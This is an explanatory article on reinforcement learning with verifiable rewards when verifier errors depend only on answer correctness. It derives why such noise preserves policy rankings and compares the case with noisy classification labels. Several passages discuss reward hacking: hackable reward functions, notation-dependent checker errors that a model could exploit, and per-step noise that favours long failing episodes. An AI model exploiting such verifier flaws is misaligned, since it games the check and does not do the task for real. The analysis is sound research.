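# Reward invariance when verifier noise depends only on answer correctness

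## What is verifier noise that depends only on correctness?

Verifier noise is error in the automatic marking of a language model's answers during training. Developers improve models at mathematics and programming by having a program mark each answer right or wrong, then adjusting the model to make answers marked right more likely. The program can reject a correct fraction because the answer key writes the same number differently, or pass buggy code because no test reaches the bug. These mistakes matter because the training process uses no other evidence of which answers were good.

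The harm a verifier's mistakes do depends on what makes them more or less likely. In the simplest case, the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the answer is actually correct. This is called class-conditional noise, where the two classes are correct and incorrect answers. The central result is that, up to a known limit, this noise does not change which model is best.

### How the training works

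The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named it in *Tulu 3*, a recipe for the later stages of training a language model. An older approach trains a second model to predict human ratings and uses its predictions as the reward. RLVR replaces that second model with a check, typically comparing the answer with an answer key or running a set of tests.

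*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training problems automatically, describes the basic training loop. The model receives a question and generates several answers. A verifier, which may be a program or another model, gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the loop repeats with another question.

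A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy and write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. The policy's expected reward is the average reward over infinitely many sampled responses. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the probability that the verifier accepts a response. With a perfect verifier, it would equal the policy's true accuracy, s, which is the probability that a response is correct.

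Training raises the expected reward by many small changes to the parameters. The policy gradient is the direction of change that raises it fastest. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which treats a whole response as a single action, gives the formula:

gradient of expected reward = average over sampled responses of [ reward × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that moves the parameters to make response y more likely. Each sampled response pushes the parameters towards producing it again in proportion to its reward, so a response with reward 0 contributes nothing.

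In practice, trainers first subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from every reward. If the baseline does not depend on the response being scored, subtracting it does not change the average direction of the update. Probabilities sum to one, so pushing equally towards every response, in proportion to how often the policy produces it, has no net effect. A good baseline makes individual updates less erratic. It also gives a rejected response a negative score, so the update pushes the model away from it.

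Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm that most studies of verifier noise use, and it takes its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same question. For a group of responses to one prompt, the score of response i, called its advantage, is

A_i = (r_i − m) / d

where r_i is the reward of that response, m is the mean reward in the group and d is the standard deviation. (Implementations add a tiny constant to d to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose the verifier accepts three responses out of eight. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.484, so each accepted response gets an advantage of about 1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If the verifier accepts only one of the eight, that response gets about 2.65. And if it accepts all eight, or none, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning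 from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that an advantage of this kind measures only how a response compares with its peers. It adds that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions on which nearly all the answers receive the same mark.

### Two error rates and one index

Let r* be the true correctness of a response, equal to 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is not, and let r̃ be the reward that the verifier gives. In RLVR, "correct" usually means that the final answer is right, but this is a design choice. A designer who also wanted sound reasoning would count a right answer reached through faulty steps as incorrect.

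The two rewards can disagree in two ways. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule-based checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the answer key has 1/3. A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, as when a language model judge passes a wrong solution because of superficial cues. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the probability that a correct response is rejected, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that an incorrect response is accepted.

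A verifier with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1 accepts 20% of incorrect responses and 90% of correct ones. If a weak model produces 100 responses and only 10 are correct, the verifier accepts on average 9 correct responses and 18 incorrect ones, so two thirds of the answers it rewards are wrong. This share is high mainly because the model is so rarely right. Training can still use these rewards, because a correct response is four and a half times as likely to earn one as an incorrect response.

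The standard measure of the contrast is Youden's index, J, which statisticians have used since 1950:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

Youden's index, J, is the acceptance rate of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds its theory of noisy RLVR around J. A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0 the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and below 0 the verifier accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones.

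Noise is symmetric when the two rates are equal. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, produces symmetric noise by reversing each verdict of an accurate grader with the same probability. A reversal rate of 10% gives a J of 0.8. Different pairs of rates can have the same J. For example, symmetric noise at 15% has a J of 0.7, as does the verifier with rates of 0.2 and 0.1.

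### The condition

Any verifier has an FPR and an FNR on a given set of responses. Class-conditional noise requires a good deal more. Given r*, the verdict must be independent of everything else about the prompt and the response. Put as a formula, for every prompt x and every response y,

P(r̃ = 1 | x, y) = 1 − FNR if y is correct, and FPR if y is incorrect

with the same two numbers throughout.

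Verifier noise depends only on correctness when the probability that the verifier accepts an answer depends only on whether the answer is right. All right answers share one acceptance probability, and all wrong answers share another. A wrong answer that came close is therefore as likely to be accepted as a wild guess that is wrong, and neat presentation does not improve the odds.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, express the same idea with a single random number between 0 and 1, generated without regard to the prompt or the response. The verifier accepts an incorrect response if the number is at most FPR, and a correct one if it is at most 1 − FNR. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, the verifier accepts any response when the number is below 0.2, rejects any response when it is above 0.9, and gives the true verdict when it is in between. That middle range has length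 0.7, which is J. When J is positive, it is therefore the share of cases in which the verdict depends on whether the response is correct. In the other 30% of cases in this example, the verdict is the same for any response, so it is right only by chance.

A checker that rejects correct answers whenever they contain a particular bracket notation breaks the condition, because its errors depend on notation as well as correctness. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built this as one of the error patterns for *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. If a tenth of the correct responses use that notation, the checker has a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.1. A checker that rejects correct answers at random might have the same FNR, but here the model can avoid all the rejections by changing its notation.

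Egashira and colleagues call this second kind of error systematic. They point out that under class-conditional noise, the FPR and FNR stay constant throughout training, however much the model's responses change. With systematic errors, both rates can drift as the model produces more or fewer of the responses that trigger the errors.

El Mansouri and colleagues use a slightly looser condition, in which the two rates may differ between prompts but not between equally correct responses to the same prompt. Unlike the strict condition, this allows for a verifier that is noisier on hard problems than on easy ones.

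### How real verifiers err

Tested verifiers differ in whether they more often reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports results for two verifiers that Cai and colleagues tested on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. By contrast, AceMath-7B-RM, a language model trained to score mathematical answers, rejected 39.2% of correct responses and accepted only 2.0% of incorrect ones, according to the survey, on test sets whose incorrect answers were artificial corruptions.

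| Verifier | FPR | FNR | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.896 |
| Language-model verifier on MATH-500 | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.502 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.588 |
| Example verifier | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

All four values of J are well above zero, but they are averages, so they do not show whether the noise depends only on correctness. An FPR of 33.6% could mean that every incorrect response has a 33.6% chance of being accepted, or that about a third of incorrect responses are always accepted and the rest never are. Both cases produce the same table entry, but only the first is class-conditional.

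For rule-based checkers and test suites, the second reading is nearly always the right one. Ordinary software returns the same verdict each time it processes the same response, so its errors must depend on the prompt or the response. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, notes that a wrong program that passes a weak set of tests does so on every attempt, whereas most studies of noise assume a new random flip each time. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers reject 14% of correct responses on average across several mathematical datasets, and that the share grows as the model writing the responses gets stronger. If the noise were class-conditional, with the same rates everywhere, this share would not depend on which model wrote the responses.

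Strictly class-conditional noise is something experimenters inject, as Hou does, more than something deployed verifiers exhibit. It is useful as a baseline for judging the effects of systematic error, because it isolates what happens when a verifier is unreliable but gives the model nothing to exploit.

### The claim

Suppose that a verifier's errors satisfy the condition and that its FPR and FNR sum to less than one. Then the expected verifier reward is an affine function of true accuracy, meaning a constant plus a multiple of it. The constant is the FPR and the multiple is J. For the verifier with rates of 0.2 and 0.1,

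expected verifier reward = 0.2 + 0.7s

A policy that is never right earns an average reward of 0.2, one that is right half the time earns 0.55, and one that is always right earns 0.9. The noise narrows the range of expected rewards but preserves their order, so the more accurate of any two policies has the higher expected reward. The policy that maximizes expected reward under the noisy verifier therefore also maximizes the expected true reward.

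## Why does such noise leave the best policy unchanged?

The proof uses only the definitions of the two error rates and the fact that expected reward is an average. It calculates the expected reward of a single response, then averages this over all the responses a policy produces.

### The derivation

Take one response y to one prompt. The verifier reward r̃ is either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability that it equals 1:

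E[r̃ | y] = P(r̃ = 1 | y)

Class-conditional noise allows only two values for this probability: 1 − FNR if the response is correct (r* = 1), and FPR if it is incorrect (r* = 0). One expression covers both cases, because either r* or 1 − r* is always zero:

E[r̃ | y] = (1 − FNR) × r* + FPR × (1 − r*)

Collecting the terms that contain r* gives

E[r̃ | y] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) × r* = FPR + J r*

Now average over the policy's responses. FPR and J are the same for every response, so they come outside the average. What remains inside is the average of r*, which is the true accuracy s:

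E[r̃] = FPR + J s

This last step requires class-conditional noise. If the acceptance probability also depended on an answer's layout, one straight line would no longer describe every policy.

Suppose a verifier has an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, and a policy with 30% accuracy writes 1,000 responses. On average, the verifier accepts 270 of the 300 correct responses and 140 of the 700 incorrect ones, or 410 in total, so the expected reward is 0.41. For a policy with 60% accuracy, it accepts 540 correct responses and 80 incorrect ones on average, so the expected reward is 0.62. The formula gives the same values: 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41 and 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.62.

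Rad and colleagues write the same line in terms of p, the probability of an incorrect response, as (1 − FNR) − Jp. El Mansouri and colleagues state it separately for each prompt, which matters when error rates differ between prompts.

### Every policy keeps its place

Compare two policies with true accuracies s₁ and s₂. The FPR appears in both expected rewards and cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

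(FPR + J s₁) − (FPR + J s₂) = J (s₁ − s₂)

If J is positive, the difference has the same sign as s₁ − s₂, so the more accurate policy has the higher expected reward. Every gap shrinks by the factor J. The 30-point gap in accuracy between the two policies above becomes a gap of 0.21 in reward. (What happens at J = 0 and below is the subject of a later section.)

The argument applies to any pair of policies, so the noise preserves their whole ranking, not only which one is best. This matters because training seldom reaches the best possible policy. It moves through a series of slightly different policies, ideally each with a higher expected reward than the last. If the noise preserved only the best policy, true accuracy could fall during training even as expected reward rose.

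*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and as hackable if, for some pair of policies, one function ranks the first higher and the other ranks the second higher. When J is above zero, the expected noisy reward and the true reward are equivalent.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, any two reward functions that are not equivalent are hackable, unless one of them values every policy the same. Their simplest argument uses mixtures of policies. Suppose that two reward functions never rank any two policies in opposite orders. Then one policy is best under both functions, and another is worst under both. Following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise gives a mixture whose value rises steadily with λ under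 either function. Any third policy has the same value as the mixture at some λ = α under the first function and at some λ = β under the second. If α and β differed, the mixture with λ halfway between them would be better than the third policy under one function and worse under the other. This would contradict the assumption, so α and β must be equal for every policy, and the two functions order all policies identically.

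A mixture of two distributions over responses is also a distribution over responses, so the argument applies directly to a model that writes one response and receives one reward. If the model is flexible enough, a noisy reward whose average is not a rescaled copy of the true reward will therefore misrank some pair of policies that the model can represent. Training may never encounter that pair, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from a guarantee of hacking.

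The list of harmless changes to a reward function is short. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) states that two reward functions order all policies alike if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Class-conditional noise uses all three, as a rearrangement of the noisy reward makes visible:

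r̃ = J r* + FPR + random error with mean zero

Multiplying by J is positive scaling. Adding FPR to the reward for every response, right or wrong, is potential shaping, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) traces to work from 1999. Potential shaping assigns a number to every state and rewards the agent for changes in that number. Over an episode, these rewards add up to an amount that depends only on the starting state, so every policy receives the same total from them. If the verifier's random draw counts as part of an action's outcome, the random error is S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

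### The gradient keeps its direction

Knowing that the ranking survives does not yet say which way a training update points. Replacing r̃ by its expected value for each response splits the plain policy gradient in two:

expected gradient = FPR × average of ∇ log π(y | x) + J × average of [ r* × ∇ log π(y | x) ]

The first average is zero, because giving every response the same reward has no net effect. The second is the gradient that a perfect verifier would give. The expected gradient under noise is therefore J times this clean gradient, so it has the same direction and, in the running example, 70% of the length.

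A policy with one parameter, the log-odds of a correct response, illustrates the cancellation. If its current accuracy is 0.3, ∇ log π is 0.7 for a correct response and −0.3 for an incorrect one. With a perfect verifier, only correct responses contribute, and the gradient is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. With the noisy verifier, correct responses contribute 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.189, since the verifier rejects a tenth of them. Incorrect responses contribute 0.7 × 0.2 × (−0.3) = −0.042, since it accepts a fifth of them. The sum is 0.147, which is 0.7 times the gradient with a perfect verifier.

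El Mansouri and colleagues prove the same result for a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Full group normalization and the KL penalty complicate the analysis, and a separate section covers them. The result also applies only to the average update. The update from any one batch of responses can point in a different direction, and noise makes this more likely.

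### The same rule in utility theory

Decision theorists have long used the rule behind this result. In expected utility theory, an agent gives each possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* states that the utility function representing a set of preferences is unique only up to positive affine transformation. The LessWrong entry *utility function* gives the example of an agent choosing between chances of different ice creams, whose choices stay the same if all the utilities are doubled, halved or increased by 5.

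A policy is the same kind of gamble, yielding a correct response with probability s and an incorrect one otherwise. These outcomes are worth 1 and 0 under the true reward, and 0.9 and 0.2 on average under the noisy verifier. Multiplying the true values by 0.7 and adding 0.2 gives the noisy averages. Individual rewards are still 0 or 1 and often wrong, but this makes no difference because the objective is the average reward.

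The analogy also explains why the condition on binary rewards is so weak. A straight line passes through any two points, so with only two outcomes every change of values is affine. The only remaining requirement is that a correct response is still worth more than an incorrect one, which means J is positive. With three or more outcomes, the new values need not lie on a line, and a change that keeps the outcomes in order can still change the ranking of gambles over them.

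The proof assumes one pair of error rates for all prompts, one verdict per episode and two levels of reward. The result can fail if any of these assumptions does not hold.

### Error rates that vary between prompts

Under the looser condition that El Mansouri and colleagues use, both error rates may depend on the prompt x. The identity then holds prompt by prompt, and the overall reward is

expected verifier reward = average over prompts of [ FPR(x) + J(x) s(x) ]

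where s(x) is the policy's accuracy on prompt x. The policy does not choose its prompts, so the FPR terms add the same amount to every policy's reward, even if they differ widely from prompt to prompt. J(x) is a different matter, because it multiplies accuracy. If J is the same everywhere, the ranking survives. If it varies, it acts as a weight, and a gain in accuracy counts for more where the verifier is better.

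Consider two equally common prompts. The verifier has a J of 0.9 on the first and 0.3 on the second.

| Policy | Accuracy on first prompt | Accuracy on second prompt | True average | Average of J × accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 90% | 0.65 | 0.315 |
| B | 70% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.390 |

Policy A is truly better by 5 percentage points, but policy B's noisy reward is higher by 0.075. B is 30 points ahead on the first prompt and 40 points behind on the second, so it has the higher noisy reward whenever the first prompt's J is more than four thirds of the second's. Values of 0.9 and 0.65 would be enough, so the ranking can reverse even when the verifier is not especially bad.

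The best policy stays the best under the noisy reward if a single policy can answer every prompt correctly. Such a policy has the largest possible s(x) in every term, so no other policy can score higher under any set of positive weights. The same is true of any policy that does as well as possible on each prompt separately, even if its accuracy is below 100%. More generally, if one policy is at least as accurate as another on every prompt and more accurate on some, the noisy reward still ranks it higher.

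The noise causes problems only when a policy must do worse on one prompt to do better on another. A lookup table with a separate entry for every prompt would never face this trade-off. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts and has limited capacity and training time, so getting better at geometry may make it worse at algebra. An algorithm such as GRPO, which compares responses only within a prompt, still pushes the model towards correct answers on each prompt where J is positive. But the noise distorts how much each prompt counts when improvements on different prompts conflict.

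Large enough differences do occur. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier, working without a reference answer, rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% to the easiest quarter. If it accepted no incorrect responses, its J would be 0.51 on the hard problems and 0.994 on the easy ones. A point of accuracy gained on an easy problem would then raise expected reward nearly twice as much as a point gained on a hard one. An equal, positive FPR would widen the ratio further. These figures come from fixed sets of responses, so they show that the weights can be very unequal, but not that a model has sacrificed accuracy on hard problems as a result.

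Zhang found similar unevenness when training with weak test suites. Nearly half of the reward that the weak tests wrongly let through went to programs with real bugs, and it was concentrated on tasks that inspection could identify in advance. Yet the overall effect was small, and accuracy on held-out problems stayed within the margin that Zhang had set before the experiment. There is little other direct evidence. El Mansouri and colleagues let the rates depend on the prompt in their theory, but their experiments use one pair of rates for all prompts.

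### A verdict at every step

In many reinforcement learning problems, the agent receives a reward after each action and tries to maximize the total. Wang, Liu and Li study noise in this setting in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (2020), and their tests include Atari games. In the binary version of their model, the reward at every step is subject to class-conditional noise, meaning that it flips with a probability that depends only on its true value.

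At each step the expected noisy reward is FPR + J r*, as before. Adding up over an episode gives

expected noisy total = FPR × expected number of steps + J × expected true total

The first term is no longer constant if the policy can affect the episode's length. Suppose an agent repairs a program and, after each edit, a verifier gives 1 if it classifies the edit as useful and 0 if not. The verifier has an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0, so J is 0.9. An agent that makes 20 useless edits collects 20 × 0.1 = 2.0 on average. An agent that finishes in two edits, one of them useful, collects 2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 on average. The true totals are 0 and 1, so the noise reverses the agents' ranking.

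This verifier is better than the one in the running example, and its J is far above zero. The reversal happens because each extra step adds 0.1 to the reward regardless of what the agent does, so nine extra steps make up for one lost success. Training on this reward therefore favours long failures over short successes.

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that adding a term to a reward function preserves the order of policies, whatever the original rewards, if and only if the expected total of the added term is the same for every policy. A constant reward of FPR per step meets this condition if all episodes have the same length, but not if some policies can make their episodes longer than others.

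The direction of the bias depends on how the designer codes the rewards. If a failed step has a reward of −1 and a successful step has a reward of 0, the same algebra gives an expected noisy total of J times the true total, minus FNR times the number of steps. False negatives then penalise every step, so the noise favours agents that end the episode early. In each case, the direction depends on the sign of the average noisy reward for a step whose true reward is zero.

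Standard RLVR avoids the problem by giving one verdict per response. The FPR enters the expected reward once, regardless of the response's length, provided that the trainer does not discount the reward for longer responses. The problem can return with process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. If a trainer adds up the step scores, a policy can raise its total by writing more steps, and some incorrect steps will earn credit by chance.

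### Rewards with more than two levels

Some tasks call for partial credit. A program might earn 0 if it fails, 0.5 if it handles the ordinary cases and 1 if it handles everything. Two error rates are not enough to describe the mistakes of a verifier with three possible scores, so Wang and colleagues use a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each observed score for each true score. This is the natural extension of class-conditional noise because the noise still depends only on the true score.

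The guarantee does not extend with it. Here is a verifier that reads each level correctly at least 60% of the time:

| True level | Probability of score 0 | Probability of score 0.5 | Probability of score 1 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Partly correct programs have the highest expected score because the verifier often gives them full marks, while it gives zero to any fully correct program it misjudges. A judge could behave this way if it were lenient about missing cases but failed to recognize some unusual complete solutions. The best policy under this reward always writes partly correct programs, even though the most likely score for each level of correctness is the right one.

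Noise that keeps the levels in order can still change which of the available policies ranks best. Suppose the bottom row instead gives a fully correct program a score of 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. The expected scores are now 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8, in the proper order, and a policy that is always fully correct is again the best. A policy that always writes partly correct programs has a true average of 0.5 and a noisy average of 0.7. One that writes fully correct programs 60% of the time and fails otherwise has a true average of 0.6 but a noisy average of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52. If the always fully correct policy cannot be reached, maximizing the noisy reward selects the worse of these two.

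By the utility rule, the expected scores must be a positive affine function of the true levels. For levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, the middle level's expected score must be exactly halfway between the other two, and the top level's must be higher than the bottom level's. If policies can produce every mixture of levels, any other pattern misranks some pair of policies.

Uniform flips meet the requirement. Suppose that with probability ε the verifier replaces the true level with one of the other two, chosen at random with equal chances. For a true level r, the expected score is

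(1 − ε) r + (ε / 2) × (1.5 − r) = 0.75 ε + (1 − 1.5 ε) r

because the three levels sum to 1.5 and the two wrong ones therefore sum to 1.5 − r. With ε = 0.2 this is 0.15 + 0.7r, which gives expected scores of 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. The ranking of all policies survives as long as ε is below two thirds. With M levels the limit is (M − 1)/M, which for two levels is the familiar 50% limit on symmetric noise.

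Continuous rewards raise the same difficulty. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) divide the reward range into intervals and use a confusion matrix to move rewards at random between them. They point out that such noise can change the optimal policy, but not if it makes the expected reward a positive affine function of the true reward. El Mansouri and colleagues work with tasks in which an answer is either right or wrong, and use a threshold to convert their reward models' continuous scores into 0 or 1. With only two reward levels, a positive J is enough to leave the best policy unchanged, provided that the errors left after thresholding still depend only on correctness.

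## How does this differ from noisy labels in classification?

The mathematics of class-conditional noise comes from the older problem of training a classifier when some labels are wrong. A classifier learns from labeled examples how to assign items to categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for emails. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) traces the basic model of randomly flipped labels to 1988 and extends it to flips whose probability depends on the item's true category. Wang and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both build on this work, including its method for correcting the noise when the error rates are known.

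In classification, "class" means the item's category, but in RLVR it means whether the model's answer is right. The difference matters only when the two error rates are unequal. Label noise can then change which classifier is best, while verifier noise still leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Equal flip rates give the same line

Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, regardless of the item. A classifier's clean error, e, is the probability that it gets the true category wrong. Its noisy error is the probability that it disagrees with the recorded label. With two categories, a correct prediction disagrees with the label only if the label is wrong, and an incorrect prediction disagrees only if the label is right. So

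noisy error = (1 − e) × η + e × (1 − η) = η + (1 − 2η) e

At η = 0.2, a classifier that misclassifies 10% of emails disagrees with 26% of the noisy labels, and one that misclassifies 30% disagrees with 38%. Accuracy on the noisy labels is η + (1 − 2η) × clean accuracy, which is the verifier formula with FPR and FNR both equal to η. J is therefore 1 − 2η, and the ranking of classifiers stays the same as long as η is below 50%.

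Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry (2014), in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise*, prove a more general version that also lets the flip rate η(x) vary from item to item. An error on item x then has a weight of 1 − 2η(x), just as J(x) weights accuracy on each prompt in RLVR. If the best classifier makes no errors and every flip rate is below 50%, it remains the best. If it has an error rate of ε instead, the classifier with the lowest error rate on the noisy labels has a true error rate of at most ε / (1 − 2η_max), where η_max is the highest flip rate. If η_max is 40%, the bound is 5ε.

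The same argument applies when the verifier's J varies between prompts, with the lowest J replacing 1 − 2η_max. If J is at least 0.5 on every prompt and the best policy is wrong 2% of the time, the policy with the highest noisy reward is wrong at most 4% of the time. Uneven verifier quality can therefore do little harm when some available policy is nearly perfect.

### Unequal flip rates move the best classifier

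Now suppose that 40% of the spam in the training data has the label "not spam", while every normal email has the right label. This could happen if the labels come from users who report only some of their spam. Let p be the probability that an email with certain features is spam. The most accurate classifier answers "spam" whenever p is above 0.5. But such an email has the label "spam" with probability 0.6p, so a classifier that matches the labels as well as possible answers "spam" only when 0.6p is above 0.5, which requires p to be above about 0.83.

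Natarajan and colleagues give the general formula. If ρ₊ is the flip rate for positive items (here, spam) and ρ₋ the flip rate for negative ones,

cut-off = (0.5 − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Equal rates leave the cut-off at 0.5. With rates of 0.4 and 0, the cut-off rises to 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, and the classifier gives the less likely answer for every email with p between 0.5 and 0.83. More data does not help, because the classifier already matches the noisy labels as closely as it can. The shift is harmless only if few emails fall in that range, for example because the features nearly always determine the category.

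### Why verifier noise causes no such shift

Suppose a language model receives one email with p = 0.7 as a prompt. In the first setting, the reward is 1 if the answer matches a label with the flip rates above. In the second, a verifier checks answers against the true category but rejects 40% of correct answers at random, and it never accepts an incorrect one. The rates are 0.4 and 0 in both settings.

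| Answer | Probability that it is right | Probability that it matches the noisy label | Probability that the noisy verifier accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| "Not spam" | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.18 |

The answer "spam" earns the same reward in both settings. The answer "not spam" earns far more under label noise, because a flipped label takes the reward away from the right answer and gives it to the wrong one. The noisy verifier only takes rewards away, at the same rate for both answers.

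In terms of verifier errors, the noisy label has an FNR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0 when the answer is "spam". When the answer is "not spam", the two rates swap. J is 0.6 either way, but the FPR now depends on which answer the model gives, so it no longer adds the same amount to every policy's reward. For a policy with true accuracy s,

expected reward = J s + ρ₋ × (share of "spam" answers) + ρ₊ × (share of "not spam" answers)

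Each "not spam" answer therefore gets a bonus of 0.4, whether or not it is right. For this email, the bonus is larger than the more accurate answer's advantage, which is only 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24.

The contrast is milder for the verifier with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1. Labels that flip 10% of positives and 20% of negatives would move the cut-off to 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43. For an item with a 45% chance of being positive, "positive" matches the label 51.5% of the time and "negative" 48.5%, so the less likely answer looks better. The verifier also accepts "positive" 51.5% of the time, but it accepts "negative" more often, at 58.5%.

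The best policy stays the best here because of where the noise enters, and using reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee this. Suppose the answer key for a set of true-or-false questions records 40% of the true statements as false. A verifier that compares answers with this key produces label noise, even if every comparison is accurate. A policy that is 70% sure a statement is true would get more reward by answering "false".

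### Measures that survive unequal flips

Research on classification has found ways around the shifted cut-off. One is to change the measure of success. The balanced error is the average of two rates, the share of positive items that a classifier misses and the share of negative items that it wrongly flags. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove that

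noisy balanced error = (1 − α − β) × clean balanced error + (α + β) / 2

where α is the share of items labelled positive that are really negative, and β is the share of items labelled negative that are really positive. As long as α and β sum to less than one, the classifier with the lowest balanced error on the noisy labels also has the lowest on the true ones.

In a set of 1,000 emails, half are spam and, as before, 40% of the spam is mislabelled. Filter A catches 80% of the spam and wrongly flags 10% of the normal emails. Filter B catches 50% of the spam and flags no normal emails.

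| Filter | True error | Error on noisy labels | Balanced error on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 27% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 25% | 32% |

Filter A is better by 10 percentage points, yet filter B matches more of the noisy labels because it labels more emails "not spam". The balanced error ranks A ahead of B again because it gives each labelled group half the weight, so it does not matter that the noise has moved 200 emails from one group to the other. Menon and colleagues also show that, apart from rescaling, no other weighted sum of the two rates keeps a straight-line relation under every such corruption. Youden's index J, computed for a classifier instead of a verifier, equals one minus twice the balanced error.

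Balanced error gives a rare category the same weight as a common one, which a designer may not want. Natarajan and colleagues keep ordinary accuracy as the goal and reweight the mistakes. In the spam example, missing an email labelled "spam" counts 0.7 and flagging one labelled "not spam" counts 0.3. The weighted noisy error is then a straight-line function of the ordinary clean error. But the right weights depend on the flip rates, which the designer must know or find by tuning. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that in most problems, noisy labels do not determine the most accurate classifier when the flip rates are unknown. Ranking policies under class-conditional verifier noise does not require knowing the rates.

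### Symmetric losses

Training a classifier usually means minimizing a loss, a smooth penalty that stands in for the error rate. A straight line for the error rate does not guarantee one for the loss. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, give a sufficient condition for classification with k categories. They call a loss symmetric if, for any prediction, its values for all k possible labels add up to the same constant C. Suppose a label is wrong with probability η, and each wrong category is equally likely to replace the right one. The right label then contributes (1 − η) times the clean loss, and the wrong labels contribute η / (k − 1) times what remains of C. Together,

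noisy loss = C η / (k − 1) + [1 − η k / (k − 1)] × clean loss

The multiplier is positive when η is below (k − 1)/k, so with ten categories, the best classifier stays the best as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong.

The usual training loss for classifiers and language models is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label, and it is not symmetric. With two categories, the losses for the two possible labels add up to 2.41 when the model's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, but to 1.39 when the probabilities are equal. Mean absolute error, which adds up the differences between the model's probabilities and the label's (1 for the labelled category and 0 for the others), is symmetric. Few convex losses, which are the easiest to minimize, are symmetric. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) shows that, under some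 natural restrictions, only one convex loss for many categories is symmetric.

Expected reward in RLVR is already a symmetric objective. If a policy gives the labelled answer probability u, its mean absolute error is 2(1 − u) and its expected reward is u, so minimizing the error is the same as maximizing the reward. Maximizing the probability of a right answer therefore gives RLVR the tolerance to noise that classification gains by replacing its usual loss.

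### Wrong answer keys

An error in an answer key is a label error, but it can still satisfy the condition for class-conditional noise. Take multiple-choice questions with K options, and suppose that with probability η the key shows a wrong option, chosen uniformly at random. The verifier rejects a correct response whenever the key is wrong, so the FNR is η. It accepts an incorrect response only if the key shows that particular option, so the FPR is η / (K − 1). Both rates are the same for every answer, and

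J = 1 − η − η / (K − 1) = 1 − η K / (K − 1)

This is the multiplier in the formula for symmetric losses, with k = K.

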